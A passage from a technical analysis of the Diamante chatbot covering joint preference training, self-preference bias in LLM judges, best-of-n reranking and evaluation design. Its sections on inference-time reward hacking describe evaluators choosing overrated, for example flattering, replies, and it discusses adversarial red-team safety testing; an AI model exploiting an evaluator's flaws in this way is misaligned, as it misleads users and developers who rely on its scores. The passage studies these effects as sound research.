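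In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both types ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, much worse than guessing.

The effect was smaller on realistic data, and in one case it was reversed. The averages below cover six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

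| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same kind, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

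Razin and colleagues don't know why the implicit models did better when they moved from chat to mathematics and code. Their theory also makes simplifying assumptions, such as fixed hidden states, though the experiments trained every layer. The first two rows are the relevant ones for Diamante, because its evaluator both learns from and ranks casual replies. Its candidates also often express the same idea in different words, as the two hairball remedies did. A separate score layer is therefore the better choice, and it adds very little to the model.

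### When a model judges its own writing

An evaluator that shares a network with the generator might favour replies that resemble the generator's writing. The HAF-RM experiments found such a bias when the two shared layers. Most other research on this bias concerns language models that developers prompt to act as judges. That task differs from producing a preference score, but it raises the same concern.

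A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this by comparing how the model and outside judges rank the same answer. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is $3 - 1 = 2$ places. A model isn't penalized for writing strong answers, since the outside judges will also rank them highly.

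Recent tests have found that some models favour their own text when judging, while others favour text they didn't write. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text, nine favoured the other text, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own writing (0.307) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the strongest against it (−0.229). By contrast, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared judges with human labels and with six unrelated judges, and found self-preference in most pairs of related judges and generators.

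*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) concludes from existing research that self-preference is real but small and uneven, and largely due to style. Its own data show no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model over other models. It also cites work in which judges scored text higher when they found it more predictable, regardless of who wrote it. But predictability doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that judges found about equally predictable. Even among the most predictable texts, measured self-preference was 1.48 on a coding benchmark, where 1 means no bias, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark.

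In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), disguising the author by changing superficial cues such as word choice reduced harmful self-preference. But a judge can still recognise an answer by the opinion it expresses. Disguise also doesn't remove the more serious risk of sharing layers, which is that if those layers represent a false claim as true, the generator may write it and the evaluator may fail to catch it.

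PLATO-XL writes all the candidates in Diamante's reranking, and the evaluator could favor those most typical of PLATO-XL. It would then select the dull, probable replies it is supposed to avoid. Diamante's training works against this by ranking annotators' replies above PLATO-XL's. A developer can check for this bias by measuring how strongly preference scores correlate with generation probabilities among candidates that people rated equally good.

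### Which option suits a dialogue system

For a team with data like Diamante's, a shared network with a score layer is a sensible starting point. The annotators have approved every reply, so the team doesn't need to train an evaluator first as a filter, and the same replies provide a generation loss that should help the evaluator generalise. It is an open question whether to apply the two losses in the same step or in alternating phases, but a small trial comparing them would take few resources.

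A team that is satisfied with its generator has less reason to update the shared layers. It can freeze the generator and train an adapter for the evaluator, which leaves the generated text unchanged and avoids storing a second network. If memory isn't a constraint, a separate evaluator trained with a generation loss is easier to replace when preferences change.

Safety is the best reason to add a second model even when a shared one ranks replies well. A separate classifier trained on explicit labels can reject every candidate reply, and if it comes from a different base model, it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the generator. It can also be small, since it only has to recognise unsafe replies, not choose the most engaging one.

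## Selecting the reply when the model is in use

When a user writes a message, Diamante's generator samples 20 candidate replies by top-k sampling with $k = 10$. The same network gives each finished candidate a preference score, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This kind of reranking is called best-of-n selection, here with $n = 20$. Lu and colleagues don't report results for other values of $n$, or how much of Diamante's improvement comes from this step alone.

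### What 20 candidates cost

Scoring a candidate requires processing only one more token, because the network already processed the others while generating it. Generating the candidates takes more computation, because each consists of different tokens that the network has to produce one by one. With 20 candidates averaging 14 tokens each, the system generates 280 tokens and processes 20 more for scoring, compared with 14 generated tokens without reranking.

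A processor can generate the 20 candidates in parallel, and they share the stored hidden states of the context. The user therefore waits about as long as the longest candidate takes. But the system can't show anything until the last candidate is finished, whereas it could show a single reply word by word. On a busy service, the extra computation also leaves less capacity for other users.

### What picking the best of n does

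Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than reply $r$, and $F^-(r)$ the probability that it scores lower. If no two replies have the same score, best-of-n returns $r$ with probability

$$p_n(r \mid c) = F(r)^n - F^-(r)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no candidate scores higher than $r$. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which every candidate scores lower than $r$, so $r$ isn't among them. Suppose the highest-scoring reply has a 1% chance of appearing in any one sample. With 20 samples, it is selected with probability $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A reply from the bottom half of the scores is selected only if all 20 candidates come from the bottom half, which happens about one time in a million.

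The usual measure of this shift is the KL divergence, the average of $\log (p_n/p)$ over the replies that the system returns. The drift penalty in reinforcement learning limits the same quantity. For best-of-n, the standard bound is

$$\text{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The bound on the KL divergence between returning the highest-scoring of $n$ replies and plain sampling comes from replacing each candidate's score with its percentile $u$ among the generator's replies. A single sample's percentile is uniform between 0 and 1, while the highest of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The log-ratio of the two densities is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. Since the average of $\log u$ for the highest percentile is $-1/n$, the bound is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 20$, this is 2.046 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a returned reply is typically about $e^{2.046} \approx 7.7$ times as probable as it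 was under plain sampling.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers had used it as an exact value. If a generator can write just two replies and they are equally likely, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many samples it draws. For a chatbot that often repeats the same short replies, the divergence is therefore smaller than the formula gives.

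Beirami and colleagues also proved that, by the evaluator's scores, best-of-n beats a single sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. This is because each of the $n+1$ samples is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n chooses from $n$ of them.

| Candidates, $n$ | Highest possible win rate over one sample | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.81 |
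| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 2.05 |
| 40 | 97.6% | 2.71 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 |

Going from one candidate to five takes four extra generations and adds as much as 33 percentage points, while going from 20 to 40 takes 20 extra generations and adds at most 2.4 points. People will prefer the selected reply less often than these figures suggest, because they don't always agree with the evaluator.

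### Why more candidates can make replies worse

When an evaluator reranks candidate replies, a reply can get the highest score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a badly overrated reply. This problem is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

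Suppose the quality of replies follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator scores 99% of replies correctly. The other 1% are no better than the rest on average, but the evaluator scores them above all the others, perhaps because they flatter the user. Whenever the candidates include any of these replies, the system selects one of them.

| Candidates, $n$ | Chance that an overrated reply wins | Average quality with a perfect evaluator | Average quality with this evaluator |
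|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| 40 | 33% | 2.16 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.51 | 0.92 |

The winning score rises all the way down the table, but real quality peaks at around 20 candidates and is lower at 100 than at five. Where quality peaks depends on how common overrated replies are. If they made up 0.1% of replies instead of 1%, quality would keep rising beyond 100 candidates.

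#### Evidence from experiments

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of over-optimisation, which they call reward hacking, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, average quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

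In their main experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, stood in for human judges. The researchers trained much smaller evaluators on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by AlpacaRM, with 25% label noise in some runs. With some of these evaluators, AlpacaRM's score for the selected reply rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while the evaluator's own score kept rising. If an evaluator disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, not reranking at all worked best. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce over-optimisation in reranking, but it can't show where human approval would peak, because a reward model has biases of its own.

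More recent work helps to explain when the decline begins. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treated selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few candidates, the group with the higher average score tends to win. With many, the group with the more widely spread scores wins, because it produces more extreme values. If both groups follow bell curves, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

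$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}$$

where $g$ is the correct answers' lead in average score divided by the difference between the two groups' spreads. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average. If the spread of the wrong answers is larger by 0.4, $n^*$ is about 23, but if it is larger by 0.3, $n^*$ is about 259. A safe number of candidates for one evaluator may therefore be far too many for another.

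Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so the conditions for over-optimisation were common. The formula doesn't directly apply to casual replies, which aren't simply right or wrong.

#### Making selection more cautious

One remedy that Khalaf and colleagues tested is soft best-of-n, from their earlier work. The system multiplies every score by a strength $\lambda$, then picks a candidate at random using the probabilities from Luce's choice rule. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With $\lambda = 1$ and three candidates that score 3.0, 2.5 and 0, the probabilities are 60%, 37% and 3%. An overrated reply with a narrow lead therefore often loses, but one with a huge lead still wins nearly every time. In a controlled test on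 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, the researchers reversed the evaluator's ranking within the top 5% of replies. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave results about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unusual replies. They train a small network to predict the evaluator's hidden states on typical replies. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar replies, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary selection peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

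The penalty may suit mathematics better than chat. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the evaluator gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty favoured answers in the familiar format. Casual chat has no required format, and the most typical replies are often the dull ones that Diamante is meant to avoid. Using a smaller $n$ is a simpler protection, and sampling from only the ten most probable tokens already keeps out many strange replies.

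### Choosing n

Theory gives some support to tuning $n$ before trying anything more complicated. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ achieves the best possible win rate, provided the evaluator usually orders pairs of typical replies correctly. This condition is a natural one for Diamante's evaluator, which learned from pairs. The guarantee doesn't cover a badly chosen $n$, because too many candidates can still cause over-optimisation.

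A developer can choose the number of candidates, $n$, with blind comparisons on held-out conversations. For each of several hundred contexts, the generator produces 100 candidates, and the evaluator selects the top-ranked candidate among the first 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100. People then compare each selected reply with a separately sampled one. Doubling $n$ changes the selection only half the time, so many judgments can be reused for two values of $n$. With 400 contexts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect the small benefit of going from 20 candidates to 40. A developer should therefore choose the smallest $n$ that isn't clearly worse than the best.

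Khalaf and colleagues offer a method called HedgeTune that can reuse one set of ratings for every $n$. People rate replies from across the evaluator's range, which gives an average rating $q(u)$ at each score percentile $u$. The expected rating of the selected reply is then

$$Q(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

HedgeTune finds the $n$ at which $Q$ stops rising. For Diamante, the percentiles should come from candidates for the same context, because its scores aren't comparable between contexts. Most of the ratings should also go to replies near the top. With 20 candidates, the selected reply has a 64% chance of being in the top 5% of replies, and with 100 it has nearly the same chance of being in the top 1%. A few dozen ratings spread evenly over the range would give almost no information about these replies.

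### When every candidate is poor

Best-of-n always returns a reply, even if all 20 candidates are bad. Diamante's score can't show when this happens, because it only ranks replies to the same context.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured how the problem grows with the number of candidates, using a small model that continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. Over 1,000 test prompts, the number of unacceptable replies that the evaluator accepted rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though average quality improved. On hard prompts, extra candidates mostly gave the evaluator more chances to make a mistake.

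Their remedy is to let annotators reject every candidate and to treat rejection as one more option, with a fixed score of 0:

$$P(r_i \mid c) = \frac{e^{s(c,r_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{s(c,r_j)}}$$

A positive score now means that people are more likely to accept the reply than to reject everything. The threshold must rise with the number of candidates, $n$, because the best of many is more likely to pass by luck. Rho and Lee set it at 0.26 for four candidates and 0.75 for 32. Checking after each batch of 16 candidates, up to a total of 32, reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63 and lowered average quality only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

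Diamante's annotators already made such rejections, because they were told to write their own reply when no candidate was suitable. A developer could train on these rejections without new annotation, but would have to decide whether revising a candidate counts as accepting it. If it does, annotators accepted a candidate for 59% of utterances. If only unedited selections count, the figure is 18%, and the evaluator will learn a much stricter standard.

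When no candidate passes, the system can sample another batch, ask the user a question or use a prepared reply. It could also keep sampling until one passes. Beirami and colleagues show that if 5% of replies pass, this takes 20 samples on average and beats a single sample 97.5% of the time by the evaluator's scores, compared with at most 95.2% for the best of 20. The divergence is also larger, at 3.0 nats. But in a difficult context the search could take hundreds of samples, so it needs a limit. The system still needs a separate safety check, such as LaMDA's filter.

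### Distilling the selected replies

A developer can avoid generating 20 candidates for each message by training the generator to write the selected replies directly. In this method, called distillation, the generator writes 20 candidates for each of many contexts, the evaluator picks one per context, and the developer fine-tunes the generator on those replies with the ordinary generation loss. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs in this way. Lu and colleagues don't use distillation for Diamante.

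With 100,000 contexts and 20 candidates for each, the developer generates 2 million replies once. Each later reply takes one generation instead of 20, so the savings offset the initial sampling after about 105,000 replies, not counting the fine-tuning itself. The contexts need no human labels, so they can come from ordinary conversations. The developer should leave out contexts in which every candidate was poor, because the generator would otherwise learn to imitate the least bad reply.

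Distillation also makes the evaluator's mistakes harder to undo, because the generator learns them. With reranking, a developer can replace a faulty evaluator and get better replies immediately. In the example where 1% of replies are overrated, a generator that perfectly imitated the best of 20 would produce an overrated reply 18% of the time, even without reranking.

Reranking the distilled generator's replies with the same evaluator makes this much worse. Picking the best of 20 replies, each already the best of 20, is equivalent to picking the best of 400, so an overrated reply would win 98% of the time. A developer who distils should therefore return a single sample or choose $n$ again using new human judgments.

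Fine-tuning Diamante's shared network on the winning replies with the generation loss alone changes the layers that the scores depend on. The developer can keep the preference loss during distillation, or save a copy of the original network if the evaluator will be needed again.

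## Testing whether the method improved the model

Lu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge Diamante's single replies, its conversations with itself and its conversations with people. The workers gave scores of 0, 1 or 2 for coherence, informativeness, safety and engagingness. For engagingness, 0 means the worker doesn't want to talk to the speaker, 1 means the speaker is rather boring but acceptable, and 2 means the worker would like a long conversation. A reply that scores 0 for coherence also scores 0 for informativeness and safety, so better coherence can raise all three scores.

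Three workers scored each sample without knowing which model had produced it, and the majority score counted. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.433 for single replies, 0.468 for self-chat and 0.424 for chats with people. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.433 means that two raters agreed about 72% of the time. This agreement is moderate, and the majority score doesn't show the disagreement, because a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote.

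### Results of the three human evaluations

For the single replies, each system answered 100 contexts from Diamante's test set. For self-chat, each model played both speakers for five rounds from each of 50 opening lines. For the last test, Baidu's own data specialists chatted with Diamante and four commercial chatbots for 7 to 14 rounds on 20 topics popular with users of a deployed chatbot.

| Test | System | Engagingness | Coherence | Informativeness | Safety |
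|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | PLATO-XL | 1.56 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| | Annotator's reply | 1.83 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.92 |
| | Diamante | 1.93 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Self-chat | CDial-GPT | 0.140 | 0.484 | 0.400 | 0.660 |
| | EVA 2.0 | 0.960 | 1.508 | 1.352 | 1.764 |
| | PLATO-XL | 1.240 | 1.788 | 1.624 | 1.788 |
| | PLATO-XL, generation loss only | 1.600 | 1.912 | 1.820 | 1.908 |
| | Diamante | 1.860 | 1.948 | 1.920 | 1.988 |
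| Chats with people | Siri | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| | XiaoIce | 1.15 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.79 |
| | Xiao AI | 1.20 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| | Tmall Genie | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| | Diamante | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.98 |

CDial-GPT (104 million parameters) and EVA 2.0 (2.8 billion parameters) are earlier Chinese dialogue models. The row marked "generation loss only" shows PLATO-XL fine-tuned on the annotators' replies without the preference loss.

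Diamante beat every other system on every measure. The evidence that it improved on PLATO-XL is strong, since it scored clearly higher both on single replies and in self-chat. PLATO-XL did much better on single replies (1.56 for engagingness) than in self-chat (1.24), probably because annotators had approved every earlier turn of the test contexts, whereas in self-chat a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

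The result against human replies is weaker. Diamante scored higher than the annotator on engagingness in 14 of the 100 contexts. If every difference was a single point, the averages imply that the annotator scored higher in 4. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The comparison also favours Diamante, because it picked its reply from 20 candidates while the annotator submitted only one.

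Chats with people are the most realistic of the three tests, but they provide the least evidence about the method. They did not include PLATO-XL without Diamante's training, and the commercial bots differ from Diamante in size, data and purpose (Siri, for instance, is mainly a voice assistant). The comparison shows that Diamante was a good chatbot for its time, but not whether the method made it better.

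#### How much weight self-chat can bear

The paper's main claim, a 50% gain in engagingness, comes from self-chat, where the average score rose from 1.24 to 1.86. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the scale had run from 1 to 3, the same judgments would have given averages of 2.24 and 2.86, a gain of 28%. The rise of 0.62 points is more meaningful because it would be the same on either scale.

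Self-chat also has no human participant. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of having crowdworkers evaluate chatbots. They advise some scepticism about conversations that no human guides, though they accept that such tests have proved useful. In their data, using self-chat instead of chats with people made a moderate difference. Workers found BlenderBot more human than a version that hadn't been fine-tuned on dialogue in 54% of comparisons based on chats with people and 61% of those based on self-chat. They found BlenderBot more interesting than a version that wrote shorter replies in 85% and 73%, respectively.

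Lu and colleagues also trained CDial-GPT on Diamante's data, which raised its self-chat engagingness from 0.140 to 0.480 and its coherence from 0.484 to 0.968. The method can therefore improve a model other than the one that wrote the candidates. But CDial-GPT still scored far below a PLATO-XL that hadn't been trained on the data, so good data did not make up for a weak starting model.

### What the ablation leaves mixed together

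Lu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing joint training to measure what it contributes. They trained PLATO-XL on the annotators' replies with the generation loss alone, which raised self-chat engagingness from 1.240 to 1.600. The full method, which includes joint training, reached 1.860. The dataset therefore accounts for 0.36 of the total gain, and joint training for the other 0.26.

Those two figures are less precise than their three decimal places suggest. All the engagingness averages are multiples of 1/50, so they evidently come from 50 conversations per model, one for each opening line. Out of 100 possible points, Diamante scored 93, the version without joint training scored 80, and PLATO-XL scored 62. If no conversation scored 0, the 95% interval is about 0.09 to 0.43 for joint training's contribution and 0.18 to 0.54 for the dataset's. Any zeros would widen both intervals. Joint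 training and reranking probably helped, but we can't tell from these data whether they helped less than the dataset did.

A more serious problem is that the ablation changed two things at once. It removed the preference loss, and it also selected the reply by generation probability instead of preference score. The table shows the self-chat engagingness scores the paper reports and the combinations it leaves out.

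| How the system picks a reply | Trained with the generation loss only | Trained with both losses |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | not tested | not tested |
| Most probable candidate | 1.600 | not tested |
| Highest score from a separate evaluator | not tested | not tested |
| Highest score from the shared network | not possible | 1.860 |

Each missing entry would answer a practical question:

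- **Joint loss without reranking.** If a random sample from the jointly trained network were better than one from the other network, the preference loss would have improved the text itself. If the two were equal, the whole 0.26 would come from choosing among candidates.
- **A separate evaluator reranking the plain generator.** If this matched 1.860, a developer could keep the two models apart and lose nothing but memory. DIRECTOR's frozen version and GRM's preference-only version are controls of this kind for other systems, but the paper reports none for Diamante.

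Selecting by probability also makes the baseline hard to interpret. The tests of Meena and BlenderBot suggest that the most probable of 20 samples is often a little better than a random one, so the baseline may not be weak. But we can't tell without a score for random samples.

The dataset's 0.36 is similarly limited as evidence. It shows that 84,000 well-written utterances improved a model pre-trained on social media comments. But Lu and colleagues did not compare this with fine-tuning PLATO-XL on an equally large set of ordinary conversations between people, so the result doesn't show that writing the utterances with the model's help was better than collecting such conversations.

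### The ranking test against chance

Lu and colleagues ranked each annotator's reply against the seven displayed candidates. Ranking by preference score put the annotator's reply first in 54.4% of cases, while ranking by generation probability put it first in 11.2%, which they describe as almost random.

A random ranking would put the annotator's reply first in 1 case out of 8, or 12.5%. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. For a random ranking of eight replies, its expected value is

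$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.340$$

Preference scores reached 0.693 and generation probability 0.295, so generation probability was below chance on both measures. Its gap from chance is small but unlikely to be luck. If the test covered all 6,684 test turns that had candidates, generation probability got about 749 first places, while chance would give about 836, with a standard deviation of 27.

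#### Why probability can do worse than guessing

The seven rivals are samples from PLATO-XL, which naturally finds its own writing probable. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over replies and $q$ the annotators'. The average log-probability that the model gives to each kind of reply is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}[\log p(r)] = -H(p), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}[\log p(r)] = -H(q) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

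Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a writer is. If the model and the annotators are equally unpredictable, the entropies cancel and the annotators' replies score lower by the KL divergence, which is never negative. Top-k sampling widens the gap because it restricts the model to its k most probable tokens, while annotators can use any token.

The way people write adds to this effect. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that natural text has a much lower probability per token than beam-search output, and suggests that people avoid stating the obvious. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), human text was generally less predictable to language models than their own text, with AI-assisted text in between. Diamante's annotators revised 40% of the test utterances and wrote 41% from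 scratch, so most of the replies to be identified by probability were AI-assisted or human text, the two less predictable kinds.

This reasoning predicts a score far below chance, but the actual score was just below it. This is probably because the generator that ranked the replies had been fine-tuned on annotators' replies, which made such replies more probable. The candidates came from PLATO-XL before this fine-tuning. Reply length may also matter, because a longer reply has a lower total probability unless the developer averages over tokens.

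Probability is therefore a poor baseline for this test, because it is biased against the right answer. Beating it by 43 percentage points is only weak evidence of the evaluator's judgment. Comparing the evaluator's 54.4% with the chance rate of 12.5% is fairer, although part of that gap may come from recognising human writing. In use, the evaluator chooses among 20 replies that all come from its own generator, and neither comparison measures how well it does this.

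### DuSinc: joint training without recorded rejections

The paper's appendix applies joint training to DuSinc, a Chinese dataset that Zhou, Xu and colleagues collected at Baidu and described in *Link the World* (2022). More than 300 university volunteers held nearly 10,000 conversations in pairs, with one playing a user and the other a chatbot. The person playing the chatbot could look up weather, restaurants, share prices and general facts, and did so for 52% of replies. When no lookup was needed, they could also see and adjust PLATO-XL's reply.

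Some DuSinc replies may therefore reflect a choice, but Lu and colleagues did not use any record of those choices. They generated the rejected replies afterwards with PLATO-XL and treated each human reply as preferred. They then trained one model with joint training and one without, and workers compared the two models side by side. The table includes the same comparison for Diamante's data.

| Training data | What workers compared | Joint training won | Tie | Joint training lost |
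|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuSinc | Single replies to 100 contexts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Diamante | Self-chat conversations | 74% | 22% | 4% |

The longer samples alone could explain why the measured benefit is nearly twice as large with real choices, because a small advantage on each reply adds up over a conversation. Suppose that each of five replies independently has DuSinc's chances of winning, tying and losing, and that workers prefer whichever model wins more replies. Joint training would then win about 77% of conversations, lose about 8% and tie the rest, which is close to the result for Diamante.

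Smith and colleagues measured this kind of amplification. In 67% of turns after the first, workers preferred BlenderBot's reply to one from a version of the model that writes shorter replies. When each conversation counted as one vote for the model that won more turns, BlenderBot's share rose to 74%. The two datasets also differ in content, because DuSinc's replies often depend on facts that the model may not have.

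DuSinc shows that joint training and reranking can help even when nobody has recorded a rejection. There is good reason to expect this. When Diamante's annotators rewrote a turn, they had found none of PLATO-XL's seven samples suitable, so an eighth would probably be unsuitable too. When they selected a candidate, a new sample would be worse seven times out of eight if they had picked the best of the seven. Newly sampled replies can therefore fill the role that Diamante's loss gives the displayed ones nearly as well. The annotators' choice matters mainly because it determines which reply counts as preferred.

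A direct and inexpensive test would be to retrain Diamante on the same contexts and final replies, but replace every candidate shown to annotators with a new sample from PLATO-XL. If the resulting model were as good, anyone with a set of human conversations could use the method without building Diamante's interface. Records of annotators' selections would still be useful for testing the evaluator.

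### The adversarial safety test

Diamante's ordinary conversations were very safe, with an average safety score of 1.988 out of 2 in self-chat. To test harder cases, Lu and colleagues asked annotators to talk to PLATO-XL about sensitive topics, such as self-harm, discrimination and conspiracy theories, and provoke unsafe replies. The annotators then edited each unsafe reply to make it safe, producing 1,000 contexts, each with an unsafe and a safe reply.

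On 100 of these contexts, workers judged 76% of Diamante's replies safe and none of PLATO-XL's. PLATO-XL scored 0% largely because annotators had kept only contexts on which it had failed.

Testing two models only on prompts that the first one failed can make them look very different even if they are equally safe. If each fails on 20% of all prompts and their failures are unrelated, the first will score 0% on the selected prompts and the second will score 80%. Diamante and PLATO-XL are related, so their failures probably overlap more than that, and some of the improvement is likely to be real, but the gap between 76% and 0% doesn't measure how much.

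Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in reading and reasoning tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Test sets built to defeat one model lowered every model's score, but lowered that model's disproportionately. When the researchers removed examples that were easy for one model, other models fine-tuned from the same base also scored much lower. Diamante starts from PLATO-XL, so these contexts may be harder for it than for an unrelated chatbot. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites an analysis concluding that the conditions for comparing such attacks across systems are rarely met.

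The 76% is informative by itself. With 100 replies, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 83%, so between a sixth and a third of replies to provocative messages of this kind were unsafe. That is too many for a public chatbot without a separate filter, but a respectable result for a model whose training data avoided sensitive topics.

The evaluator also ranked the safe reply above the unsafe one in 80.7% of the 1,000 contexts, where chance is 50%. PLATO-XL's probabilities did so in 2.7%. Again, PLATO-XL had written the unsafe replies and a person had amended them to make the safe ones, so it may have given the unsafe replies higher probabilities because they were its own wording rather than because they were unsafe. Diamante's 80.7% may also be partly due to its evaluator scoring human wording higher.

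### The loss of lexical diversity

Diamante uses a narrower vocabulary than PLATO-XL. Lu and colleagues report Distinct-1 and Distinct-2, which are the number of different words and the number of different pairs of adjacent words, each as a percentage of the total in the replies.

| | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| PLATO-XL | 32.78 | 79.21 |
| Annotators' replies | 33.35 | 82.25 |
| Diamante | 28.47 | 77.61 |

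The annotators' replies were more varied than PLATO-XL's, so imitating them doesn't obviously explain the drop. Reranking may explain it if the evaluator keeps choosing replies with the same kinds of enthusiastic or sympathetic phrase. Longer replies could also be a cause, since common words recur more often in longer text. Diamante's replies scored higher for informativeness and may well be longer, but the paper doesn't give their length.

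The human evaluations would probably miss repetition across conversations, because a worker who reads one conversation can enjoy a phrase that a regular user would see every day. Other automatic measures barely changed, while the human scores changed a lot. Word overlap with the annotators' replies, for example, rose only from 15.78 to 16.25. Lu and colleagues reasonably trust the human scores as a measure of quality, but repetition across conversations needs a separate test.

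### A test plan for a current model

Someone repeating this work should expect smaller effects, because Diamante already scored 1.93 out of 2 on single replies and a current model would have even less room to improve on that scale. Comparing two systems directly avoids this ceiling, as well as the large day-to-day variation that Smith and colleagues found in scores for a single model.

#### Which systems to compare

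Five systems, all starting from the same model and using the same contexts, would fill the main gaps:

- **A:** the generator trained with the generation loss only, returning one random sample
- **B:** the network trained with both losses, returning one random sample
- **C:** A's generator, with a separately trained evaluator choosing the best of 20
- **D:** B's network, choosing the best of 20 by its own score
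- **E:** the same as D, but trained with newly sampled rejected replies in place of the displayed ones

Comparing B with A shows whether the preference loss improves the text. Comparing C with A shows how much reranking helps, comparing D with C shows how much sharing a network helps, and comparing D with E shows how much it helps to record which candidates the annotator saw. The separate evaluator in C should start from the same base model and learn from the same preference pairs. Otherwise a difference between C and D could come from the data. Training each system at least twice with different random seeds would also help, since one lucky run can look like a better method.

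#### How many contexts one comparison needs

Published evaluations are often too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) studied statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. If 65% of people prefer one chatbot, a test with 100 people will detect this more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 people will detect it only about 30% of the time. For rating scales, the paper found that the most common design, with three workers and 100 items, usually detects only differences of at least a fifth of the scale. Diamante's gain from joint training, measured over 50 conversations, was 0.26 on a two-point scale, or 13% of the scale. For summaries, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) similarly found that samples of 50 to 100 reliably detected only large differences.

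Take the comparison between D and C. Ties don't show which system is better, so what matters is the share $w$ of decided comparisons that D wins. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decided comparisons needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w - 0.5}\right)^2$$

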